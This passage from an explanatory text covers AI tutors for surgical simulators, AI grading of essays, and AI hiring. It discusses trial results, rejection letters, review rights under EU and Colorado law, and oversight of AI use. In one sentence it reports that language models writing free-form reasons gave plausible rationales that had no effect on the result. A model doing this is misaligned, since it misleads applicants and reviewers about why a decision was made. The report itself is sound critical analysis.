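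Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, went back to the recordings to see what else had changed. They compared 180 measurements from the first and last practice attempts of the AI group and the group without feedback, and used 14 neurosurgeons as the standard. In the AI group, 52 measurements that the tutor had not taught changed significantly without a matching change in the other group. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, chance alone would produce about nine such changes, so most of the 52 are probably real, although many of the measurements overlap.

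Students with the AI tutor did less damage to healthy tissue and reached the surgeons' standard, while students without feedback did more damage than at the start. But the AI group's dominant hand slowed to below the surgeons' range. Unlike the AI group, the students without feedback removed tumour faster by the end, and the gap in removal rate between the two groups was about a third of the surgeons' average.

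The metrics help to explain this, since all four involve the non-dominant hand and none rewards removing tumour. One measurement that was not taught, how abruptly the force changed, fell below the surgeons' range, which might happen when a lower value is always treated as better.

Slowness may be acceptable in a beginner if it makes the work safer. The surgeons who rated the videos gave the AI group higher marks for economy of movement than the group without feedback, even though the AI group moved more slowly. Still, someone has to notice that learners are giving up speed for safety and decide when to start teaching speed. An instructor could track a few measurements that the tutor does not teach, such as the amount of tumour removed, and step in when they get worse.

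### Prompts during the operation

The next trial used ICEMS to teach trainees rather than to assess them. The system compares the trainee with an expert standard every 0.2 seconds on five metrics, and gives a spoken instruction when the trainee differs from that standard by more than one standard deviation for at least a second. It has separate instructions for too much and too little force with the forceps, so it no longer always treats less force as better.

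Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, randomly assigned 97 medical students to three groups. Students in the first group heard instruction from the AI during the task and afterwards watched ten-second clips of their own errors. Those in the second had a neurosurgery resident in the room who could talk to them, answer questions and demonstrate. Those in the third had no help during the task but saw their scores after each attempt, so they also received some feedback.

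On the fifth practice attempt, the AI group scored 0.33 higher than the instructor group and 0.27 higher than the group that only saw its scores, but the AI was still prompting its students during that attempt. On the realistic tumour, where nobody got help, the AI group averaged −0.23, the instructor group −0.26 and the scores-only group −0.34, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Surgeons rated the groups' performance in that operation at 4.30, 4.11 and 3.47 respectively, and only the difference between the AI group and the scores-only group was statistically significant.

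The unprompted results indicate that the AI taught about as well as an instructor in the room, and that help during the task was probably better than scores afterwards. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that the AI taught more efficiently than people did.

Students in the instructor group improved quickly at first, then fell back by the fifth attempt. They pressed harder with the forceps than at the start, and their risk of injuring healthy tissue rose. This points to a weakness in human teaching, since an instructor can't see force on a screen and may be watching the other hand. Yilmaz and colleagues also suggest that the instructors got tired. The instructors had not seen the AI's measurements, so these results don't show what they could do with them.

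### Instructors who see the AI's measurements

Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, tested this with 87 medical students. ICEMS detected the errors in all three groups. In the first group, the AI voice gave the instruction. In the second, coloured lights alerted a resident, who read out the AI's exact words. In the third, a resident saw the same lights but could put the advice in their own words and adapt it to the student.

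When learners operated on the realistic tumour without help, average scores were −0.35 for those trained with the AI voice, −0.32 for those trained with the resident who read the script and −0.14 for those trained with the resident who adapted the advice. The last group scored significantly higher than both others and had lower risks of bleeding and injury than the AI voice group. All three averages were below zero, which is still in the novice range.

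The same group reported more negative feelings, such as frustration, than the students with the AI voice, and found the content harder. A team that chose between the methods based on how students felt might have picked the one that taught them less.

Two features of the trial weaken the case for the combination. One resident gave all the adapted teaching and two others read the script, so the third group may have had a better teacher. The groups' overall scores also did not differ significantly in the sixth practice attempt, the first after the prompts stopped. The researchers suspect fatigue, but the advantage that reappeared on the realistic tumour would be more convincing if it had persisted through that attempt.

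The trials make more sense side by side. The table shows how far the AI tutor led each kind of instructor on the realistic tumour, where no student had help:

| Trial | What the instructor could do | AI tutor's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues, 2022 | Teach remotely from a list, without the AI's data | +0.53 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024 | Teach in person and demonstrate, without the AI's data | +0.03 |
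| Giglio and colleagues, 2025 | Read out the AI's words in person | −0.03 |
| Giglio and colleagues, 2025 | Adapt the AI's alerts in person | −0.20 |

The AI's lead shrinks and then reverses as the instructors' working conditions improve. The trials used different tutors and timetables, so the table can't show which improvement mattered most. No trial compared instructors with and without the AI's data in otherwise identical conditions. A hospital would need that comparison before buying the software for its teachers. ICEMS produced the scores in every row and was also the tutor in the last three. The group that develops the system ran all three trials, and Yilmaz has a patent pending on the method.

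Pooling the results does not settle the matter. In *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues (2026) combined the ICEMS scores from the 2022 and 2025 trials. The AI was 0.76 ahead of the instructors in one trial and 0.12 behind in the other, so the average lead of 0.32 does not represent either result. For the 2025 trial, they compared the AI with residents who read out the AI's words, so that result mostly reflects who delivers the feedback.

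Shah and colleagues also cover a 2025 trial by Sun and colleagues, in which 124 students learned with a different AI tutor, with a human tutor or alone. Experts rated the AI group 3.90 and the human group 4.20, but the difference was not significant. Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, found that AI tutoring had a small advantage of 0.20 points in expert ratings, but this result depended on one study with a high risk of bias. They conclude that the evidence does not support replacing instructors.

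### Do video highlights point to the right moment?

Real operations have no simulator to record force, so AI systems have to work from video. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) examined a system that analyses video of a surgeon stitching during robot-assisted prostate removal. It classifies each short clip as low or high skill and highlights the frames it weighted most heavily. The researchers trained it on videos from the University of Southern California and tested it there and at hospitals in Houston, Texas, and Gronau, Germany.

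Two trained raters marked the moments that justified a low score, using criteria that expert surgeons had agreed on. Surgeons scored low on needle handling if they grasped the needle three or more times, and on driving it through tissue if they made four or more adjustments or pulled the needle back out.

The researchers then measured how well the highlights matched the raters' marks. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters also marked, and recall is the share of frames the raters marked that the system also highlighted. A system that highlights everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two measures across all settings, from very few highlights to very many, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Raters marked about 30% of a typical clip, so random highlighting would score about 0.3.

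| Needle handling | Original highlights | After training on human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Houston | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gronau | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The original highlights were better than chance but often pointed to the wrong moment. For needle driving in California, they scored only 0.43.

The highlights were also less reliable for some surgeons than for others. In California, needle-handling highlights scored about 0.54 when the patient had a smaller prostate and 0.47 when it was larger. The two groups scored the same in Gronau, while in Houston the scores were higher for larger prostates. When medical students stitched a model in a laboratory, the highlights were less reliable for men. A training programme therefore has to repeat the fairness check on its own trainees rather than rely on one from another hospital.

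To improve the highlights, Kiyasseh and colleagues added a module that learns directly from the raters' marks. The table shows its results. The module also helped the groups that the original highlights had served worst, and slightly improved most of the skill scores. But it barely improved the highlights for needle driving, perhaps because that movement varies more.

The original highlights were based on the weights that the system used to calculate the score, and the researchers assumed that frames with more weight mattered more. The new module instead predicts where a person would see a fault, whether or not that moment affected the score. These predictions may be more useful to learners, who want to find their faults. But they don't show what produced a low score, which a surgeon who disputes it needs to know.

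A highlight also leaves the learner to work out what went wrong. Feedback such as "You grasped the needle three times here; try to set the angle on the first grasp" would be easier to act on. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a 2026 review, describes a system that sorts errors under the headings of a rating scale that surgical teachers already use. Trainees engaged more with feedback in this familiar form. Kiyasseh and colleagues had yet to test whether highlights or better wording speed up learning.

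Trials on robotic surgery simulators suggest that the content of the feedback matters. *Status of the application of artificial intelligence (AI) in robotic surgical skills* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies with an average of 22 participants. In a 2024 trial by Ma and colleagues, trainees who got AI feedback between two rounds of stitching improved their needle-handling score by 0.30, while the score of those who did not fell by 0.02. Weaker trainees benefited most. In a 2022 trial by Brown and colleagues, trainees moved small objects between pegs and received automated ratings of their skill. The ratings may have made them more aware of their level, but did not make them learn faster. The results may differ because a rating gives a trainee less to act on than advice does, but trials this small could also differ by chance.

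### Teachers who review AI grades and comments

A teacher who checks AI grading has to review both the grade and the comment. The grading systems described earlier send doubtful scores to a person, but an essay can get the right grade and a useless comment. "Use more evidence" is so general that it might apply to half the class. A more useful comment is "Your second paragraph claims that the policy failed but gives no figures; add one from the source text", because the student knows what to change and the teacher can check the comment against the paragraph in seconds.

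A comment can also be wrong when the grade is right, because the comment may rest on a single criterion score. At the error rates Zhao and colleagues found for such scores, roughly one comment in three could be based on a wrong score. The teacher should therefore see the passage before the comment, for the same reason that a recruiter should see the evidence before a written rationale.

At 20 seconds per comment, a teacher needs 40 minutes to review four software-generated comments on each of 30 essays. The teacher could reduce this time by asking the software for only the two most important points per essay, which may also be as many as a student will act on.

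The Montreal results hint at how teachers should use those minutes. Learners did no better on the realistic task when a resident read out the AI's words than when the AI voice gave the feedback, but they did better when the resident adapted the advice. If the same is true of essays, a teacher adds little by only clicking "approve" and more by rewriting the comment for a particular student. Surgery and essay writing differ enough that a school should test this.

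In such a test, half of the students, chosen at random, get comments that their teacher has edited, and the rest get the AI's comments after a quick check for errors. A week later, everyone writes an essay on another topic without help, and a colleague who doesn't know which students were in which group grades it. Grading revisions of the first essay would be quicker but misleading, because students can raise their grades by following the comments without understanding them. One class is too small to reveal a modest benefit, so several teachers would have to pool their results.

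Approval rates also rise when teachers stop reading the comments, so a high rate doesn't show that the comments are good. The school can check whether teachers are reading by slipping a few wrong comments into the queue, as in the test for recruiters, and counting how many the teachers remove before any student sees them.

### Chasing the metric, differences in technique, and transfer

Learners will practise whatever raises the score. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that ICEMS and the experts' rating scale focus more on instrument handling than on the result of the operation. The four metrics of the Virtual Operative Assistant have the same focus. A trainee could therefore score well and leave much of the tumour behind. Scoring the amount of tumour removed as well would fix this, but trainees might then cut too boldly. A safer approach is to teach some measurements and keep others hidden.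 If the taught measurements improve while the hidden ones get worse, the trainee is probably learning to raise the score rather than to operate better.

Experts also differ in technique, so a deviation from their average is not always a mistake. If experts' values follow a bell curve, about a third lie more than one standard deviation from the average, where ICEMS starts to count an error. Requiring an error to last a second removes some false alarms. A team can find out how many remain by testing the system on experts who did not contribute to the standard and counting the prompts they receive. This check is more important because the 14 neurosurgeons who set the standard in the 2023 study were all men from one university.

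Human judgement is no more reliable as a standard. In the 2024 trial, two surgeons rated the same videos, and their exact scores agreed barely better than chance (kappa 0.02). Their rankings correlated at only 0.26, and the AI's score correlated with their average at 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 means that one measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other's rankings, which weakens Yilmaz and colleagues' suggestion that the AI's score and the surgeons' ratings might be interchangeable.

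When experts disagree, the trainee's results can help to settle the question. If a trainee holds the instruments unusually far apart but removes the tumour with little bleeding and no damage, the instructor has good reason to ignore the prompt. Software should let instructors switch off a prompt for one trainee and record why. If many instructors switch off the same prompt, the system owner should review the standard.

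The hardest objection is that gains on a simulator may not carry over to patients. The "realistic" task in the Montreal trials used a harder tumour on the same simulator, on the same day. Students had only five or six practice attempts, and in one robotic study that Zhang and colleagues review, ten were not enough for most novices to reach expert level.

The wider literature has the same gap. Gorini, de la Plaza Llamas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, found 37 studies of AI for assessing or training surgical skill. Only about five used material from real operations, and three tested their system at other centres. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training*, a 2026 review of 13 studies, reports that most of them lasted a single session and did not check what trainees retained.

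In a better test, trainees would return after several weeks and operate without prompts on something other than the simulator, and surgeons who don't know how they were trained would assess them. Giglio and colleagues report that studies with animal tissue are under way. Until such results are available, a hospital can use these tutors for early practice, since an instructor will still watch the trainee's first real operations.

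### Using a training score to certify or select

A hospital that stores years of simulator scores will be tempted to use them for more than choosing a learner's next exercise. Certifying a learner, for example, requires much stronger evidence.

The evidence for the Virtual Operative Assistant's accuracy is limited. The system misclassified 4 of 22 novices (18%), but with so few people the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 40%. It classified all 28 skilled participants correctly, but could still plausibly misclassify up to about 10% of such people. The groups were also easy to tell apart, since they ranged from medical students to practising neurosurgeons. An examiner has to distinguish a resident who is just ready from one who is not quite ready, but the study sorted people by stage of training rather than readiness.

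Before a training score can count towards a certificate, the organisation needs new evidence on several points:

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the score predict real work? | Ratings of later operations by surgeons who have not seen the score |
| Does it cover the job? | A panel's check of what it omits, such as the tumour left behind or the response to a complication |
| Would a second test give the same result? | Scores from the same people on two different cases, without prompts |
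| Where should the pass mark be? | Results for people close to the border, with the cost of each kind of error |
| Is it fair to different groups? | Error rates by group, including left-handed trainees |

The last row matters because groups can be very small. Only 9 of the 87 students in the 2025 trial were left-handed, too few to show whether the system treats left-handed students fairly.

The test conditions also have to change. During practice, trainees repeat a task until they pass, and the calculation above shows how often luck alone could get them through. An examination needs a fixed number of attempts, a case the trainee has not rehearsed, and the same version of the software for everyone. Old practice scores don't meet these conditions, so the organisation should collect new scores. It should also tell trainees in advance which sessions count. If every session might count, trainees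 have a reason to avoid difficult exercises and hide mistakes, which makes the tutor less useful for learning.

Selection needs different evidence again, because it depends on how good someone will become rather than how good they are now. Two older studies in Zhang and colleagues' review provide evidence against using early simulator scores for selection. In one, from 2012, doctors who learned robotic skills faster also regained them faster after a break, but everyone reached the same level after retraining. In the other, from 2016, the researchers concluded that using the simulator to identify surgical talent early was neither feasible nor necessary.

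An early score may also reflect opportunity, since an applicant whose medical school owns a simulator has had more practice. A residency programme that still wants to use early scores could first give every applicant the same practice, then record the scores without acting on them. Several years later, it could check whether the scores predicted anything about the residents it admitted, but it couldn't check this for the applicants it turned down.

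## Explaining a rejection and reviewing it on request

A rejected applicant may be the only person who can see that a decision rested on a mistake. Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Let's Get You Hired*, quote a job seeker whom a company turned down three times for a management role. After contacting the hiring manager on LinkedIn, the job seeker learned that a recruiter had seen no experience of managing people. The job seeker had this experience, but the recruiter had not understood what a "staff engineer" does. Software that compares job titles could easily make the same mistake. Employers need a way to find such errors that doesn't depend on an applicant happening to contact the hiring manager.

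### From notice to reply

The procedure has five steps:

1. The employer gives notice before anyone applies. It says that software will score applications, what evidence the software uses, and how to ask for another arrangement. An applicant with a stammer can then object to automatic transcription before it affects a score.
2. The rejection comes with an explanation, so that the applicant knows what there is to dispute.
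3. The applicant can see the transcript and the facts taken from the CV, and correct them.
4. On request, someone who took no part in the decision reads the evidence and can change the result.
5. The employer replies, saying what the reviewer looked at and why the result changed or stayed the same.

Correction comes before review because a reviewer who reads a transcript with errors will repeat them. Correction applies to facts, such as the date of a licence. A score of 3 for record-keeping is a judgement, so the applicant can dispute it only by asking for a review.

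Employers often forget to decide in advance whether an applicant may add new evidence. If only those who ask for a review can send a better example of their work, the procedure rewards persistence. In the technician example, totals between about 3.3 and 3.9 were too close to the cut-off to settle the case. The employer could ask everyone in that range the same question, whether or not they complain.

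A successful review should also give the applicant another chance at a job. If the employer fills the job in three weeks and the review takes six, an applicant whose review succeeds is too late for that job. The employer could keep one interview slot open until the period for requests has passed, or promise an interview for the next similar vacancy.

When a reviewer reverses a rejection, the system owner should check the rest of the batch for the same fault, because most affected applicants will not have asked for a review.

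### What to tell the applicant

A useful explanation includes the criterion on which the application fell short and the evidence behind the score on that criterion. It also describes what the software did, what people did, and how to challenge the result. That criterion must have decided the outcome, which the employer can check by raising the score and recalculating the total.

Here is a letter to the technician applicant from earlier, whose total fell from 3.7 to 3.3 when reviewers corrected one score:

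> Thank you for applying to be a maintenance technician. We are not inviting you to an interview. Software scored your application on four criteria, and two of our technicians then scored it themselves. Your final total was 3.3 out of 5, and we invited people with 3.6 or more. You scored 4 for finding the fault, 3 for explaining it clearly, 3 for keeping accurate records and 2 for knowing this type of equipment. The software had given you 5 for record-keeping because of your CV's layout. Our technicians changed this to 3 because your CV mentions routine record-keeping but no record that other people relied on. If that score had stayed at 5, we would have invited you. The link below shows your transcript and the facts we took from your CV. Please tell us by 30 March if anything is wrong. You also have until then to ask for a review and send one example of your record-keeping. A technician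 who has not seen your application will read it and reply within two weeks. These scores apply only to this vacancy, because other jobs have different criteria.

If an employer specifies what evidence was missing, a rejected applicant knows what to send for a review. For example, they might send a log they once kept that let the next shift trace a recurring fault. A vague reason, such as "Other candidates matched our requirements more closely", would be safer for the employer but would give the applicant nothing to respond to.

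The letter takes little work to produce because the review screen has already stored the scores, the reason for the change and the passages, which the software can insert into a template. A language model asked to write the reasons freely might give plausible ones that had no effect on the result, as happened in the tests of written rationales.

### Why advice on what to change can mislead

The letter says what would have changed this result, which is a narrower claim than what will work next time.

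Suppose the applicant practises and raises the score for clear explanation from 3 to 4. With the original weights, the total rises from 3.3 to 3.6, enough for an interview. The next employer gives knowledge of the equipment a weight of 0.4, finding the fault 0.3, explanation 0.2 and records 0.1. With these weights, the same improvement raises the total from 2.9 to 3.1. If that employer also requires 3.6 for an interview, the applicant will be rejected despite following the advice.

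When the number of places is fixed, an applicant's success also depends on how well the others score. If an employer interviews the ten best applicants, the cut-off is the score of whoever comes tenth. If that score rises from 3.6 this year to 3.9 next year, a total of 3.6 is no longer enough. Even if the employer tells 50 rejected applicants how to gain 0.3 points and all of them do so before the next round, at most ten of them can get an interview.

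The model may change too. Talenteria's monthly releases could make a letter out of date before the applicant acts on it. Employers should therefore avoid the future tense. They can write "With a 5, we would have invited you", because anyone can repeat that calculation. They shouldn't write "improve your record-keeping and you will get an interview", because they can't guarantee it.

Feedback on the work itself stays useful for longer than advice about the score, which mainly helps applicants decide whether to ask for a review. If the letter links to the moment in the transcript where their explanation became confusing, applicants can work on explaining faults, a skill most technicians need.

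### What 1,919 job seekers preferred

If applicants value explanations and reviews only for correcting mistakes, an employer might be able to trade them for a more accurate system. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether this is the only reason with 1,919 US job seekers recruited through Prolific. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The researchers independently randomised six features of the systems, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

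| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrong rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | +12.9 |
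| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

Each figure is an average over all the other features. People chose systems that offered an appeal about 58% of the time and systems without one about 42% of the time. A bias audit of the kind New York City requires had less than half as much effect on their choices, perhaps because it gives a rejected person nothing to use.

Varying the error rate and the option to appeal independently allowed a sharper test. Suppose 100 qualified people apply, half of those wrongly rejected appeal, and reviewers correct half of the decisions appealed. With a 30% error rate, appeals overturn seven or eight wrongful rejections. With a 10% rate, they overturn two or three. Someone who wanted an appeal only for its corrections should therefore value it about three times as much at the higher error rate.

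The job seekers did not value an appeal, an opt-out or an audit meaningfully more as the error rate rose. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any change of less than 5 percentage points as negligible, and all three stayed within that limit, with the appeal and the opt-out changing by no more than 3 points. Human involvement did not gain value either. Its advantage was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 at the middle one and 23.9 at the highest.

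The researchers conclude that people may value procedure partly for its own sake, for instance because it shows respect. They acknowledge that their design leaves other explanations open. The screen said only that a review was "available", so people may have expected an employer whose software works badly to run bad reviews too. They may also have taken the offer of a review as a sign that the real error rate was lower than stated. A follow-up study could tell participants how many rejections the reviews overturn.

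These choices were hypothetical, and the features required nothing of the applicant, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The choices also show why people's preferences are a poor guide to what protects them. When AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, yet participants favoured that arrangement nearly as much as one in which a human decides every case. The 3-point difference did not grow as errors became more common. An employer could satisfy most of the demand for human involvement without helping anyone the software wrongly rejects.

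The number of applications is also a poor measure of approval. On five-point scales, participants rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 on average and the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still intended to apply.

### A chatbot that explains hiring decisions

Bhattacharya and Verbert built a system that can answer questions, which a letter can't. They started with interviews and design sessions with four job seekers, who wanted to know how well they fitted a job and why, what to change in their CVs, and how a recruiter would see them. The job seekers also complained that existing chatbots were too positive and asked for honest criticism.

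The system uses language models in three roles. A "recruiter" scores the applicant's fit and makes a table of gaps. A "mentor" points out strengths and suggests improvements, and a "moderator" settles disagreements between the two. Twenty other job seekers tried the system in individual sessions and rated it significantly more actionable, trustworthy and fair than conventional hiring methods.

That comparison sets a low bar, since conventional methods often give applicants no reasons. The ratings are also only impressions, and they don't show that following the advice got anyone more interviews.

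A more basic problem is that the system's "recruiter" simulates a hiring manager. If the real employer used other criteria, the chatbot can only make an educated guess about the decision. This can help someone prepare an application, but after a rejection it may lead them to fix something that nobody had held against them. An employer that wants a conversational explanation should connect the chatbot to the stored record of the decision and have it answer "the record does not show this" when the record lacks the information.

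### What European law requires

European law already gives applicants some of these rights, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the AI Act adds others. A design team can read both as a list of requirements:

| Rule | What it requires | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or consent permits one, the person can get human intervention, state their view and contest the result | A route from every automatic rejection to a person who can reverse it |
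| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of such a decision | An explanation of how the system used this applicant's data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee, interpret, override and stop, with attention to the habit of deferring to them | The review screen, and tests with planted errors |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; logs kept for at least six months; notice to the people affected | Named reviewers with enough time, and stored records |
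| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if it significantly affects the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A letter like the one above |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but one click by a recruiter does not necessarily take a decision outside it. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, token involvement does not count, and the person needs the authority and competence to change the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. A vendor whose match scores determine who gets rejected could face the same argument.

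The Court's 2025 ruling in case C-203/22 deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be.

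The same ruling limits the trade secrecy defence. A company that considers the information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Employers should make sure their contracts with vendors allow for this disclosure, because they can't give candidates an explanation that the vendor withholds from them.

The AI Act classes software for recruiting, promoting and evaluating workers as high-risk, along with software for admitting and grading students. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the duties for employment and education start on 2 December 2027. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and some news reports from that month still give the earlier date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two articles, so an employer should check its starting date separately. The GDPR's rights already apply.

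### What Colorado law requires

Colorado has specified in more detail what human review means. Its governor signed a new law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The full text, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions from 1 January 2027 in employment, education and several other fields. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day.

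The duties apply only if an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Routine choices such as adapting classroom work to a student are exempt unless they affect access to an opportunity. A surgical tutor that uses a score to pick the next exercise would therefore probably be exempt, but the law would apply if the same score were used to admit trainees.

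The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that make this test more concrete (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). According to the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), if software ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer looks at that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output had a material influence.

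An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

- They independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review and the expertise to judge the matter.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

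The technician's employer would have a good case, since two reviewers scored the file before seeing the software's result and reached a different conclusion. If the employer won, it would owe the applicant no explanation or review under this law. The applicants whom employers judge most carefully may therefore have the fewest rights to an explanation. An employer can avoid this oddity by sending the letter to everyone.

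Disagreement with the software is also limited evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who overrides outputs at random would often disagree. The test with planted errors gives better evidence.

When an output has materially influenced a rejection, the following deadlines apply. The first comes from the law itself and the others from the adopted rules, as Staney reports them:

| What starts the clock | What the employer must do | Days allowed |
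|---|---|---|
| The rejection | Describe the decision and the software's role, and explain the applicant's rights | 30 |
| A request for more information | Answer it | 15 |
| A request for human review | Confirm the request | 10 |
| A request for human review | Finish the review | 45 |

Suppose an employer rejects someone on 1 March and sends the description on 31 March, the last permitted day. If the applicant asks for a review on 5 April, the employer has until 20 May to finish. By then, 80 days after the rejection, somebody else may well have the job.

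Colorado's law sets a demanding definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to change the decision. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The adopted rules add that AI may not assist in the review. For the screen described earlier, the reviewer would therefore go through the recording and the CV themselves, without an AI summary. They can look at the original scores afterwards to find out what went wrong.

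Several limits weaken these rights. The employer must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants can correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. They are entitled to a description of the software's role and, if they ask, the name of the product and the types and sources of data, but the law does not itself require the employer to name the criterion they failed. The law also does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human and produce no score or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that omits an applicant's best answer could therefore lead to a rejection without triggering any of these duties.

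The state adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final as of 3 December 2026. Enforcement was also on hold. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law that this one replaces. The court's order pausing enforcement lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, employers generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly.

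### Suing over a rejection

Colorado's new law still lets applicants who suspect discrimination sue under older laws. It also divides fault between the employer and the developer, and voids contract terms that would make one party liable for the other's discrimination.

The leading case on who is responsible is Mobley v. Workday, the 2023 lawsuit mentioned at the start. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. In June 2026 she let most of the challenged claims proceed, without deciding whether discrimination had occurred.

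A vendor therefore can't rely on the argument that employers make the final decision. Its contracts and records should show whether the vendor or the employer set each criterion and threshold, because a court may have to decide who was responsible for a rejection.

An explanation may reveal little about why an applicant was rejected. In an earlier case, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the government's complaint, the problem emerged when an applicant submitted the same application twice with different birth dates and got an interview only as the younger person. A rejection letter that discussed only that applicant's qualifications would have hidden the role of age.

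### Paperwork or better decisions?

Critics argue that such duties produce documents without improving decisions. An employer can send a template explanation, give every reviewer a training certificate and log ten minutes per file, while reviewers keep agreeing with the software. The experiments described earlier partly support this objection, because people who could overrule biased advice often repeated the bias in their own decisions.

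Careful employers bear the cost as well as careless ones. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what its October draft would cost businesses. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The Chamber argued that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was no substitute because it would not bind later enforcement decisions.

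Others object that the duties are too weak. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill argued that people can't use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds of the decision. Thornhill proposed reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers considered. Enforcement may also be weak. For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for this law and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

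The objection is strongest against general notices such as "we may use automated tools", which give applicants almost nothing to act on. It is weaker against individual reviews, which can correct a result and give the employer rare evidence of whom it wrongly rejected.

Suppose an employer rejects 900 people, 45 ask for a review, and reviewers reverse nine of the rejections. At half an hour each, the 45 reviews take about 23 hours. The employer then reviews 45 of the other 855 rejections at random and finds two it would reverse. That rate suggests about 38 such rejections among the people who never asked, although with so small a sample the true number could be from about 5 to 130. If 38 is roughly right, reviews on request found only nine of about 47 rejections that the employer would reverse.

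Some reversals only mean that two reasonable reviewers disagree, so the employer should have a third person judge a few of the cases without knowing the earlier results. If reviewers never reverse anything, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking its decisions properly. Adding some files with known errors would show whether reviewers catch them.

Neither study of job seekers can settle the dispute, because one measured preferences and the other measured impressions. A regulator could learn more by asking employers what share of rejections they reverse on request and what share they reverse when they review a random sample of rejections. Employers could still manipulate these figures, but they would have to review some applications to produce them.

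## Monitoring the system in use and revising it

In the last example, applicants' requests for review exposed only nine of about 47 rejections that the employer would have reversed. The employer has to find the others itself. It also has to catch new faults, because a system that passed its pre-launch tests can still go wrong if applicants write their CVs differently, the job changes or the vendor updates the model. A monitoring loop means repeatedly measuring a system in use, comparing the results with set limits, and acting on them.

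### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide this work into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone checks single outputs and can change them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, someone studies many outputs over days or weeks and repairs the system. In compliance oversight, someone makes sure the organisation keeps to laws and contracts. People in every layer repeat four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The layers are roles, so in a small company one person could fill two.

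The three overseers in the video-interview example each belong to one layer:

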